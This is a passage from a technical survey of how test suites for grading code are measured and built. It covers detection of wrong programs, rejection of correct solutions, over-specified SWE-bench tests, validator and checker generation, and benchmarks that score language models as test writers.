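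Mutants are an imperfect replacement for real wrong programs. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) examined 100 coding-agent patches that had passed a benchmark's original tests but failed stricter ones. It classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. Only 6 were boundary violations and 1 was an off-by-one error, the kinds of mistakes that a mutation such as `<` → `<=` imitates. Agents may make more of these mistakes than the sample suggests, because the original tests had already filtered out errors that were easy to catch.

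### How easy and repeated errors inflate the score

Adding easily caught programs to a pool can make a weak suite look good. Suppose we start with a pool of B1 and B2 and add eight copies of a program that returns False for every year. S catches all eight copies, because 2024 should give True, so its detection rate rises from 0% to 80% even though it still misses the errors in B1 and B2.

Real pools contain many programs that are almost as easy to catch. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, one input written by the model Qwen3-32B exposed 50.8% of the wrong submissions, and 20 inputs exposed 95.7%. When the model was shown one wrong program at a time and asked for an input that would break it, it succeeded only 43.8% of the time. On a sample of 20 problems, two expert contestants exposed 56.2% with one general input and 93.3% when they could target a particular program. The two tasks used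 somewhat different sets of programs, but the model seems to have gained little from seeing the code. Its score of 95.7% is probably due largely to programs that many different inputs would break.

Extra tests of the same kind soon stop helping. With 100 random inputs per problem, Ma and colleagues got a detection rate of 82.85% and a verifier accuracy of 21.89% on problems from the contest site AtCoder. They explain the plateau by correlation between tests. If the average correlation is ρ, then n tests are worth roughly this many independent ones:

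effective number of tests = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The equivalent number of independent tests never exceeds 1/ρ. If each test catches a wrong program with probability p, the detection rate therefore levels off at about 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ). For example, if p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, any number of tests is equivalent to at most five independent ones, and the limit is about 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

The formula is an approximation, not a strict limit. If a random generator can produce an input that breaks a given program, it will eventually do so. A simpler explanation of the plateau is the mix of programs in the pool. Suppose 80% of the programs fail on half of all random inputs and the other 20% fail on almost none. Ten tests bring the detection rate to about 80%, and another ninety barely change it.

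### How TC-Bench selects its wrong programs

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, built the benchmark TC-Bench to reduce this inflation. For each contest problem, they make a matrix with a row for each wrong program and a column for each official test. An entry is 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. They give this example:

| | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 |
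|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| w2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| w3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| w4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is one program's failure signature. The rank of the matrix is the largest number of rows we can choose so that none is a weighted sum of the others, and a set of that many such rows is called a basis. Here the rank is 3, because w2 and w3 are identical and w1, w2 and w4 are independent. A basis therefore consists of w1, w4 and either w2 or w3. Luo and colleagues treat the rank as the number of independent error patterns and keep only the programs in one basis.

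Removing the duplicate changes the score. A suite containing only t2 catches two of the four original programs (50%) but one of the three in the basis (33%).

Before choosing a basis, Luo and colleagues apply three filters:

1. They drop a problem if all its wrong programs fail the same test, because that one test would give a perfect score.
2. They drop a program if it fails more than 80% of the official tests.
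3. They drop a problem if the rank of the remaining matrix is below 5. (The small example above would not survive this filter.)

A matrix usually has many possible bases, and an algorithm called WrongSelect looks for one whose programs fail in different ways. It measures the overlap between two programs by their Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = tests that both programs fail / tests that at least one of them fails

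WrongSelect starts from a random basis and evaluates every swap of one program in the basis for one outside it. It makes the swap that lowers the average similarity most, and repeats until no swap lowers it further. Because the search can get stuck on a mediocre basis, the researchers run it from 1,000 random starting points and keep the best result.

The leap-year program shows why the choice of basis matters. Let B3 be a wrong program that reverses the rule about 400 and so gets both 1900 and 2000 wrong. With tests for 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000, B3's signature is the sum of B1's and B2's, and the rank is 2. Suppose WrongSelect starts with B1 and B3. Both fail on 1900 and B3 also fails on 2000, so their similarity is 1/2. Replacing B3 with B2 lowers the similarity to 0. The new pool is more demanding because the test for 1900 catches both B1 and B3 but misses B2.

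TC-Bench is a benchmark of 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, selected from 282,458 wrong C++ programs. It includes only submissions that the contest site had labelled "wrong answer", so it leaves out programs that the site rejected for being too slow.

Luo and colleagues compared pools of wrong programs on 100 problems, using tests from Claude 4 in its reasoning mode. The model wrote LiveCodeBench-style generators for random inputs and edge cases. The tests caught nearly 100% of the wrong programs in the unfiltered pool but just over 50% of those in TC-Bench. A random sample of 20 wrong programs per problem gave scores similar to those from the full pool, because random sampling preserves the proportion of easy errors. The best result on the whole benchmark was 62.96%, from Claude 4 using He and colleagues' test-generation method.

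Both figures depend on which wrong programs the tests were run on, so neither is the tests' true strictness. The figure of nearly 100% may be accurate for a grader that receives ordinary contest submissions, many of which are easy to reject. The TC-Bench score gives rare errors much more weight and is low partly because the filters removed programs that most suites would catch. TC-Bench is therefore more useful for comparing test writers than for predicting how many wrong programs a suite will accept during training.

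### The rank depends on the official tests

Luo and colleagues also use the rank as an upper bound on the number of tests needed for a problem. The bound holds for the programs and tests in the matrix. If the rank is R, we can choose R official tests whose columns are independent, and every other column is a weighted sum of these. A program that passed all R tests would therefore pass every official test, so every wrong program in the pool fails at least one of the R tests.

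But a grader may need far fewer tests. In the example matrix, Luo and colleagues keep t1, t2 and t4, and call t3 redundant because its column is the sum of the columns for t1 and t2. Yet t3 and t4 alone catch all four wrong programs. The larger set also shows that w1 and w2 fail in different ways, which helps diagnose errors, but a grader doesn't need that information to reject the programs.

The WrongSelect case study also needs fewer tests than the size of its basis suggests. The task is to find the smallest and largest values in a window that slides along a list of numbers. WrongSelect reduced 96 wrong programs to a basis of 8, which suggests up to eight tests. According to the published signatures, four of the ten official tests (the first, fourth, seventh and eighth) catch all 8 programs.

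A more serious limitation is that the official tests define the error patterns. Luo and colleagues inspected a group of programs with identical signatures and concluded that they shared one root cause, a failure to remove old or irrelevant values correctly. But the mistakes in the code look quite different: one program compares a number with the wrong end of a queue, another calculates the window's boundary incorrectly, and a third reads a value where it should read a position. A new test could easily catch one and miss another. In the example matrix, a fifth test that w2 fails and w3 passes would raise the rank from 3 to 4.

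Generated tests reveal differences that the official tests miss. Some programs in TC-Bench failed the official tests only by giving wrong answers, but crashed or ran out of time on generated ones. The rank is therefore the number of independent patterns visible through the official tests, which may be smaller than the number of ways to get the problem wrong. R newly generated tests are also not guaranteed to catch everything, because the argument applies to particular official tests.

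A small, varied pool is still convenient for finding out what a suite lacks. Claude 4's 40 tests for the sliding-window problem caught six of the eight programs in the basis. The other two had lookup tables that were too small for the largest windows. The tests included large random lists, but none triggered these faults.

### Programs that an existing suite wrongly accepts

Another way to find difficult wrong programs is to look for disagreements between two graders. *CodeHacker* compared the correctness labels in CodeContests+, a public dataset of contest problems, with the verdicts of the dataset's own tests and found about 6,000 submissions on which they disagreed. The system targets submissions that the official tests reject but the dataset's tests accept, so by construction the dataset's tests detect none of them.

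The system's language model reads a submission, runs it on small inputs to check for suspected faults, and writes code that generates a test input. This attack succeeds if the input obeys the problem's rules, the standard solution passes and the submission fails. DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded on 64.83% of its targets with step-by-step reasoning and 23.76% without it, which suggests that finding an input that exposes a specific program's fault takes a good deal of reasoning.

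With the new tests, the true negative rate on 2,000 problems rose from about 85% to 96%. As with *AetherCode*, part of this rise was guaranteed, because the pool apparently included the programs that the new tests targeted. The new tests' effect on answers by language models is better evidence. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and Qwen3-32B's score without reasoning fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, so the new tests rejected about 2% of DeepSeek's previously accepted answers and 7% of Qwen's. GPT-5-Mini also overtook Gemini 3.0 Flash, but the change in ranking means little because they were only 0.2 percentage points apart both before and after.

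Invalid tests can inflate a detection rate too. Removing inputs that broke the problems' rules lowered the true negative rate on one half of the problems from 82.18% to 82.08%, because a few wrong programs had failed only on those inputs. The effect is tiny here, but it could be much larger for a generator that often produces invalid inputs.

Any test suite can become too closely fitted to the pool of wrong programs used to choose its tests. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* removes tests that all the faulty programs in its collection pass. This saves computation, but a discarded test might have been the only one to catch an error that the collection lacks. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* guards against this overfitting by choosing tests on one pool and measuring their detection rate on another. The two pools use different kinds of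 mutation and have no programs in common.

### Wrong patches made on purpose

SWE-ABS, the system built by Yu and colleagues, creates its own wrong programs to find gaps in a suite. They applied it to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. A coding agent writes a patch for each issue, and the project's tests, including those that the developers added with their own fix, decide whether it is correct. SWE-ABS strengthens these tests in four steps:

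1. A model writes extra tests from the issue and the developers' patch, then loosens any that depend on incidental details of that patch. It adds tests for relevant lines that have not yet run.
2. A model writes altered versions of the developers' patch that should pass the original tests but contain a subtle fault.
3. Three models vote on whether each altered patch is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the developers' patch.
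4. If a faulty patch passes the current tests, a model writes a test to reject it. If an equivalent patch fails, a model loosens the test responsible.

In one task, an agent had to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to a database program. The developers' patch converts the password to text first, but the original tests only used passwords that were already text. Twenty-five patches without the conversion passed those tests but failed a new one that used other kinds of password. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue does not mention such passwords, so whether these patches are wrong is partly a matter of judgement.

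The 30 highest-ranked agents produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Before the final count, the researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and corrected 53 suites that were over-specified. The strengthened tests still reject 1,683 patches when those 53 tasks are excluded, so over-specified tests do not explain most of the result.

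This result comes from running SWE-ABS's tests on real patches by other agents, although the system used artificial patches to help write those tests. The rise in CodeHacker's true negative rate, by contrast, came from testing a suite on the programs used to build it. The artificial patches in SWE-ABS also helped. The tests from the first step alone rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 198 tasks, and the remaining steps raised this to 251.

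All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores were all between 70.4% and 78.8%, so small changes in score could reorder them. An earlier system, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same patches and still changed the rank of 24 agents. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical, was 0.82 for SWE-ABS.

Yu and colleagues also tested 29 models that used the same simple agent software. Their original scores ranged from 8.0% to 74.4%, and 17 kept the same rank under the stricter tests. Weak tests can therefore greatly inflate scores while still ranking models of very different ability roughly correctly.

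## Rejection of correct solutions

A test suite can catch almost every wrong program by rejecting almost every program. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the tests from CodeContests, a public collection of programming-contest problems, on 1.72 million submissions to 10,166 problems. For over 4,000 of the problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs and at least 90% of the correct ones. A model training on those problems would rarely get a reward, even for correct programs.

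### Why a correct program fails

The simplest cause is a wrong expected output, as in the test "2100 should give True". Like the faulty test for 1900, this test rejects the correct `is_leap` and accepts B1.

A model often gets the expected outputs wrong when it has to work them out itself. Luo and colleagues counted how many generated tests passed on all eight correct programs they kept for each problem. When Claude 4 in its reasoning mode wrote both inputs and outputs, about 30% of its tests passed. When it wrote programs to generate the inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs, 76% did. The inputs also differed between the two methods, so wrong outputs may not explain the whole gap.

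The remaining failures probably come mostly from invalid inputs and timeouts. Contest problems usually restrict their inputs. In topological sorting, for example, the task is to order items so that each comes after the items it depends on, and the dependencies must not contain a cycle. If a test violates this restriction, there is no right answer, and a correct program may crash or print something different from the reference solution. Wang and colleagues found that only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests satisfied the restrictions of their problems.

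A valid test input can be too large for a correct method to finish in time. The timeout is a grading error only if the task allows that method. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a problem for which generated tests caught the last few wrong programs but cut the acceptance of correct ones from 100% to 11.76%. The final dataset excludes cases like this with a 20% filter on timeouts and a 25% cap on the loss of correct solutions.

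Exact matching can reject correct solutions when a task has several right answers. For example, ten items with no dependencies between them have 10! = 3,628,800 valid topological orders, but a test that compares text accepts only one. More ordinary cases include decimals rounded differently and "YES" printed instead of "Yes".

Finally, a test may be over-specified. Suppose a test requires `is_leap` to raise an error for the year 0, but the task description doesn't mention that year. The function returns True because 0 is divisible by 400, so it fails the test. Raising an error would also be reasonable, but the task doesn't require it.

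### Validators and checkers

Problem setters catch invalid inputs with a validator, a program that tests whether an input obeys the task's rules. For tasks with several right answers, they also write a checker, which reads the input and a program's output and tests whether the output is acceptable. A checker for topological sorting only has to verify that each item appears once and comes after everything it depends on, so it doesn't need a list of valid orders.

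Language models can write both the input generator and the validator, but the validator then needs checking too. In CodeContests+, one agent writes a program to generate inputs and another writes the validator. The first agent uses the validator's error messages to make corrections. The system tests the validator on the sample inputs in the problem statement. These samples are all valid, so they can expose a validator that rejects good inputs but not one that fails to enforce a rule. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a few invalid tests pass the validator for this reason.

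In *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a model writes 10 valid inputs and 30 that narrowly break a rule, then three candidate validators, and the system keeps the validator that classifies the most inputs correctly. It chooses a checker similarly, using 40 trial outputs with the verdict each should get. The model also decides the correct verdicts, so if it misreads a rule, the trial cases and the validator may share the mistake. *CodeHacker* tests checkers more directly by asking a model for a valid output that the checker rejects or a wrong one that it accepts.

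Zhou and colleagues compared five sets of tests on 7,538 problems, with 13 correct and 13 wrong human submissions per problem.

| Tests | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 46.3% | 7.7% |
| CodeContests+ | 31.6% | 8.6% |
| TACO | 26.9% | 11.5% |
| HardTests (He and colleagues) | 25.8% | 12.1% |
| AutoCode | 14.1% | 3.7% |

All five reject correct programs at least twice as often as they accept wrong ones. This is a little surprising because much of the research on test quality is about catching more wrong programs.

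On 720 recent problems, with submissions by language models, AutoCode rejected only 1.2% of correct programs. Those tests also came from a newer model, so we can't attribute the improvement to any one change. The evidence that the selection step helps is also weak, because without it the rejection rate rose to 1.3% for validators and 1.4% for checkers, which is within the margin of error.

### One correct program is not enough

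The false negative rate is 1 − TPR, so measuring it requires programs known to be correct. Many evaluations use only one, the reference solution.

Evaluators also often count tests instead of programs. In *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote suites from detailed specifications, and 88% of the tests passed on the reference implementation. If each of 20 tests independently had an 88% chance of passing, the whole suite would accept the reference only 8% of the time. Evaluators therefore usually delete the tests that the reference fails, so the remaining suite accepts the reference by construction.

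A single reference solution cannot reveal a test that copies its quirks. If the reference raises an error for the year 0, a test that requires that error passes, even though the task leaves the behavior open. To expose the test, we need a second correct program, such as `is_leap`, that handles the year 0 differently. Adding more programs that raise the same error would not help.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TestPrism*, therefore add four valid alternatives to each reference solution, all required to differ in code structure. They report results for the best agent from each of six model families. Suites by Qwen3.8 Max accepted 77% of the alternatives, the highest share, while suites by GLM 5.3 accepted only 50%. Some rejections come from broken test scripts rather than unreasonable requirements. The true rate of unreasonable requirements could also be higher than these results suggest,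 because the alternatives include only programs that pass the original benchmark's tests and so exclude any correct programs those tests wrongly reject.

Luo and colleagues use eight correct programs per problem, after finding that a single program misses some invalid inputs. One correct program can return an answer for an invalid input, while another may return a different answer or crash. Luo and colleagues found more tests to discard as they added correct programs.

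But some of the discarded tests were good. A slow correct program can time out on the same large inputs that catch inefficient wrong ones. A rule that keeps only the tests every correct program passes can therefore discard the suite's hardest tests because of one slow program. Slow programs also gave inconsistent results on different computers.

The researchers therefore rescale the running times for each problem so that the fastest correct program scores 0 and the slowest 1. They then draw eight at random from the correct programs that score 0.2 or less. If the fastest takes 1 second and the slowest 6, for example, any program that takes up to 2 seconds is eligible. Most correct programs fall in this range, so it includes far more than the fastest fifth of them. Repeating the draw gave stable results.

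Running a suite on a pool of fast programs does not show whether the suite rejects slower methods that the task allows. The pool is sensible for deciding which tests to keep, but measuring the false negative rate fairly would require a separate sample of slower accepted programs.

### Tests written for one particular fix

Over-specified tests are a bigger problem in software engineering than in contests, because an issue report rarely settles every detail of the fix. The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found material problems in 59.4%:

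- 35.5% had narrow tests, which enforce details of one implementation;
- 18.8% had wide tests, which check for functionality that the description does not mention;
- 5.1% had other problems.

One narrow test imports a function called `get_annotation`. The issue is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints and never mentions that name, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the test checks any behaviour. One set of wide tests comes from a change to a mathematics library that fixed three issues at once. The tests check all three fixes, although the task describes only one of the issues.

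OpenAI's summary says that all 59.4% have tests that reject correct solutions, while its detailed results attribute the problems to the tests, the descriptions or both. In either case, a model can follow the description and still fail. More importantly, the 59.4% covers only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%.

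Over-specified tests can also favor models that remember details of the project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks depended on a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly require. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation five months later. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and overly strict tests are among the main reasons. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a separate revision of the benchmark, which started from 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and changed 102 of them. In 75 of these 102, the tests were too narrow.

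Human developers wrote most of these tests to confirm that their own fixes worked, and had no reason to make them accept every other possible fix. The audits are therefore evidence about reusing developers' tests as graders, not about how often models write over-specified tests. But over-specification can have the same cause in both kinds of test. *AuraForge* (2026) traced 179 wrong verdicts by security tests, some written by people and some generated, and found that several kinds of error arose because the test was written against a single implementation. This affected the inputs and assertions in the human suites and the mocks (stand-ins for parts of a program) in the generated ones.

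### Detecting over-specified tests

A wrong program that passes is enough to prove that a suite is too weak. Proving that a suite rejects correct solutions is harder, because a program that fails may simply be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu ask Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol whether every reasonable fix by a competent developer who had read only the task would pass. The models answer on a scale from 1 to 4. At 1 and 2, every reasonable fix passes. At 3, the tests accept only one of several valid visible behaviours, such as the exact wording of an error message. At 4, the tests depend on how the fix is implemented. The method flags a task only if both models give it at least 3.

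The models are given the task description and the tests but not the reference fix. On 206 tasks held out for validation, they flagged 89% of those that human reviewers had found over-specified and 4% of those known to be fine. Most of these tasks were clear cases, so accuracy on borderline tasks is probably lower. The models flagged 23% of all tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro.

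Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags by running code. They took 2,186 patches that leading agents had written for flagged tasks and that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour. They asked Claude to loosen any requirements in those tests that went beyond the task description. The unrepaired program still had to fail each loosened suite, while the reference fix and the patches that had passed before still had to pass it. With the loosened tests, 61% of the failed patches passed.

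Some of those patches are probably wrong, because loosening any test allows more programs to pass. When the researchers made Claude loosen tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. When a neutral prompt allowed Claude to decline, it did not change the tests for any unflagged task, while 49% of the patches on flagged tasks passed. This is better evidence that the flags are right, but Claude was also one of the two judges, so it may have only repeated its earlier judgment.

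If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the top 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks. These gains are upper bounds, but even gains half as large would exceed many of the differences between leading agents.

### Combining the two error rates

Suppose a suite has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.70, and 20% of the programs it grades are correct. Out of 1,000 programs:

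- 200 are correct, and the suite accepts 0.95 × 200 = 190;
- 800 are wrong, and the suite accepts 0.30 × 800 = 240.

The suite classifies 75% of all programs correctly. However, it accepts 430 programs (43%), and only 190 of those (44%) are correct.

In general, if p is the share of correct programs:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR))

Precision is a poor measure of false negatives. In this example, raising the TPR from 0.95 to 1 would eliminate them, but precision would rise only from 44% to 45%. Raising the TNR to 0.95 instead would increase precision to 83%.

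The Youden index, J = TPR + TNR − 1, gives the two rates equal weight and does not depend on p. It equals the share of correct programs accepted minus the share of wrong programs accepted. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts everything, rejects everything or decides at random. A negative value means wrong programs are more likely to pass than correct ones. The suite in the example has a J of 0.65. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, J ranges from 0.46 for the original CodeContests tests to 0.82 for AutoCode.

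J gives TPR and TNR equal weight, which does not suit every use. A suite with a TPR of 0.70 and a TNR of 0.95 also has a J of 0.65. On the same 1,000 programs, it would accept 140 correct and 40 wrong ones, for a precision of 78%, but would reject 60 correct programs instead of 10. Someone choosing one program to use would probably prefer this suite, but someone for whom correct programs are scarce might not. It is therefore better to report TPR and TNR alongside J.

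We can't calculate J, or notice a grader that rejects everything, if the pool contains only wrong programs. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points this out about two collections from UOJ-Bench, a benchmark that asks models to find faults in contest submissions. All 1,525 submissions in them are faulty, so a judge that always answers "wrong" gets every verdict right without finding any faults.

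Deng and colleagues built a second benchmark, USACO-Judge, in which a third of the 900 programs are correct. A judge that always answers "wrong" is right on 67% of them and has a J of 0. They tested the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on both benchmarks, with and without tools for running code. On the harder UOJ-Bench collection, its accuracy was 88% without tools and 67% with them, so the tools appeared to make it a worse judge. On the easier part of USACO-Judge, its accuracy was 66% without tools, no better than always answering "wrong", and 86% with them.

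## Benchmarks that score language models as test writers

Benchmarks apply these measures to a fixed set of tasks, so researchers can rank models by the tests they write. We can group the benchmarks by what they give the model as input.

- **Finished code.** The model writes tests for code it is given, as in TestEval, TestGenEval and UnLeakedTestBench (ULT). Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced ULT in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*.
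- **A problem statement.** The model gets the text of a programming-contest problem, as in TestCase-Eval by Yang and colleagues and TCGBench by Ma and colleagues.
- **A software repository.** The model writes tests that should tell a good fix from a bad one. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a benchmark in *SWE-Mutation*, and *SWEPatchTest* is another.

| Benchmark | Date | Size and source | What the score measures |
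|---|---|---|---|
| TestEval | 2024 | 210 Python programs from LeetCode | coverage |
| TestGenEval | 2024 | 1,210 tasks adapted from SWE-bench | results of running the tests, including mutation score |
| ULT | August 2025 | 3,909 Python functions from public code | correct tests, coverage, mutation score |
| TestCase-Eval | June 2025 | 500 Codeforces problems with 100,000 wrong programs | detection rate |
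| TCGBench (Ma and colleagues) | July 2025 | 1,840 contest problems with about 37 wrong programs each | detection rate, verifier accuracy |
| SWE-Mutation | May 2026 | 800 repository tasks with 2,636 wrong solutions | bug reproduction, detection rate |
| SWEPatchTest | October 2026 | 619 repository tasks with 27,749 correct and 54,830 wrong patches | bug reproduction, TPR, TNR |

### Tests for given code

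In TestEval, a model writes tests to cover as much of a short program as it can or, in some tasks, to reach a particular line, branch or path. Coverage saturates here, as it does on other puzzles. Huang and colleagues tested 12 open models with 1.3 to 33 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-Coder. Each model wrote five tests per program, one at a time, with access to its earlier tests. Only half of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's tests were correct, but they ran 95% of the lines.

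TestGenEval uses code from large, well-maintained projects. The model either writes the whole test file for a source file or completes an existing one.

ULT consists of single functions that are harder than TestEval's. Huang and colleagues took Python functions from The Stack v2 and kept those with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10, which means roughly nine or more decision points. They discarded functions that depend on other code in the same project or for which they could not get three working test inputs. They then searched The Stack v2 for tests of each remaining function and kept only those for which they found none.

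A companion set, PreLeakedTestbench (PLT), contains all of ULT plus 14,260 functions whose tests may be public. The table shows the average results of the 12 models with five tests per function. The last column is calculated from the ULT and PLT figures.

| | TestEval | ULT | PLT | PLT without ULT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | 51.9% | 12.6% | 44.5% | 53.2% |
| Line coverage | 92.2% | 45.1% | 55.1% | 57.9% |
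| Branch coverage | 82.0% | 30.2% | 40.1% | 42.8% |

The article's abstract reports that 41.3% of tests on ULT were correct, but the figures for individual models average only 12.6%. These models were fairly small even for 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

### How much of the score is memory

A model may do well on public code because it saw the tests during training. The paired sets are meant to measure this contamination. The share of correct tests is about four times as high on the possibly leaked functions (PLT) as on the others (ULT). Branch coverage is also higher on PLT among functions of similar complexity. On functions with a complexity between 10 and 20, tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reach over 55% branch coverage on PLT and around 40% on ULT.

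Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to leaked tests, because they collected both sets in the same way. But developers choose which functions to test, and they may well choose those with clear behavior and simple inputs, which would be easier for a model to test even if it had never seen them. The search for leaked tests was also rough. It looked for names such as `test_` followed by the function's name, so it would miss a test with another name and could match a test of an unrelated function. The gap is therefore good evidence that scores on public code with public tests tend to be high, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from memorization.

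Huang and colleagues also compared each model's share of correct tests with its score on a separate code-writing benchmark. The correlation was 0.79 on ULT and 0.52 on PLT, which they take as a sign that ULT measures ability and PLT partly measures memory. But with 12 models, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.40 to 0.94 for ULT and about −0.08 to 0.84 for PLT. These overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

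The mutation scores do not help, because they are inconsistent. The researchers say that, for this measure, they represented PLT with all the ULT functions and 1,000 other PLT functions. With one test per function, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 16.6% on ULT and 46.1% on PLT. For both figures to be right, it would need a score of about 161% on the 1,000 additional functions.

Another way to check whether a model relies on memory is to change a familiar program. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar did this in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (March 2026), using Java and Python programs from a public collection. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model, they kept only the programs for which all of its tests passed. They then changed each program's behavior, usually by editing one line, and had the model write new tests in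 a fresh session, without using the old ones.

In one case, the original program reads a number n and then n strings, and counts the distinct ones. The changed version reads only n − 1 strings. GPT-5.2 wrote a test for the changed version with ten different strings and expected the answer 10, but that version returned 9. Of 119,163 new tests, 23,977 failed on the changed program, and 99% of these, like this one, ran the changed code and passed on the original.

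Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models rely on patterns from training, but a model could also have inferred the program's purpose and treated the change as a bug. A program that asks for n strings and ignores the last one looks wrong. For a suite that grades other programs, expecting 10 would then be correct. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite behavior, where a model shown faulty code failed by copying the faulty result into its test. Haroon and colleagues had told the models to write passing tests based entirely on the given code, so a test that expected 10 broke their instructions. But the result does not show whether the models relied on memory or made a reasonable guess about the programmer's intention.

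The study also included edits that left the program's behavior unchanged, such as renaming a variable or adding an empty `else`. The average pass rate fell from 100% to 78.9% after these edits and to 66.5% after edits that changed the behavior. It started at 100% only because the researchers had dropped every program with a failing test. If a model wrote a second suite for the same unedited program, some of its tests would probably fail. The 12.4-point difference between the two kinds of edit is therefore a better estimate of the effect of changing the behavior than the full drop of 33.5 points.

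### Tests from a problem statement

In TestCase-Eval's two tasks, described earlier, a model writes either up to 20 inputs to expose a pool of wrong programs or a single input to break one given program. It doesn't have to supply the right answers in either task. Yang and colleagues excluded problems with several valid answers and checked that ten correct programs gave identical outputs on the rest. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model chooses inputs, but not whether its tests would reject correct programs because they expect the wrong result.

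Qwen3-32B had the highest score of the 19 models on both tasks in June 2025, but the ranking depends on the kinds of errors in the programs. In the task with one wrong program, it exposed 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21.2% of those that were too slow. Gemma-3-12B exposed fewer of the programs that gave wrong answers (35.8%) but more of the slow ones (27.7%), so it would have ranked above Qwen3-32B on a benchmark made up only of slow programs.

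For TCGBench, Ma and colleagues took recent problems from the contest sites AtCoder, Codeforces and Nowcoder and had three models (DeepSeek-V3-0324, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) write 50 tests per problem, each with an input and an expected output. Few tests were left after the researchers removed those that disagreed with a correct solution. The detection rate was often below 60%, and verifier accuracy, the share of problems for which the tests caught every wrong program, was below 10%. The models' own solutions passed these tests easily. On AtCoder problems with official tests, those solutions did substantially better on the models' own tests than on the official ones, so the tests seem to miss the same errors that the models make.

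Another 2025 benchmark is also called TCGBench. Its models write programs that generate test cases, so the two benchmarks' scores are not comparable. TC-Bench is a third benchmark, for which Luo and colleagues selected wrong programs that fail in different ways.

### Tests for repository changes

A useful test for a reported bug fails on the program before the developer's fix and passes after it. Some benchmarks check only this. Because the check uses just two versions of the program, a suite can pass it and still accept other fixes that are incorrect or reject ones that are correct.

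SWE-Mutation adds 2,636 wrong solutions, called mutants, or about three for each of its 800 tasks. Coding agents, rather than fixed rules, produced these mutants. According to *SWEPatchTest*, the tasks cover ten programming languages. Sun and colleagues report two rates. The verification rate appears to be the share of test suites that fail on the original buggy program and pass on the reference solution. The detection rate is the share of mutants that the tests reject. DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from 2025, had a verification rate of 10.20% and a detection rate of 36.15%.

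It matters a great deal how these two rates fit together. If only verified suites could earn credit for rejecting mutants, and unverified ones counted as zero, the detection rate could hardly exceed 10%, unless a few tasks had most of the mutants. A rate of 36% therefore suggests one of two rules:

- **The detection rate covers only verified suites.** In that case, verified suites rejected roughly 0.10 × 0.36, or 4%, of all the mutants.
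- **The detection rate also covers suites that failed verification.** In that case, a suite that rejects every program, including the reference solution, gets full marks for detection.

Under either rule, the 36% is not the share of wrong solutions that DeepSeek's tests could reliably filter out. SWE-Mutation also has no correct solutions apart from the reference, so it cannot detect tests that accept the reference but would reject other correct solutions.

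*SWEPatchTest* fills this gap with a pool of correct patches. The researchers collected patches written by coding agents based on 23 models and labeled them correct or wrong using each task's official tests. They removed near-duplicates and kept at most 128 correct and 128 wrong patches per task. The average task has 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones.

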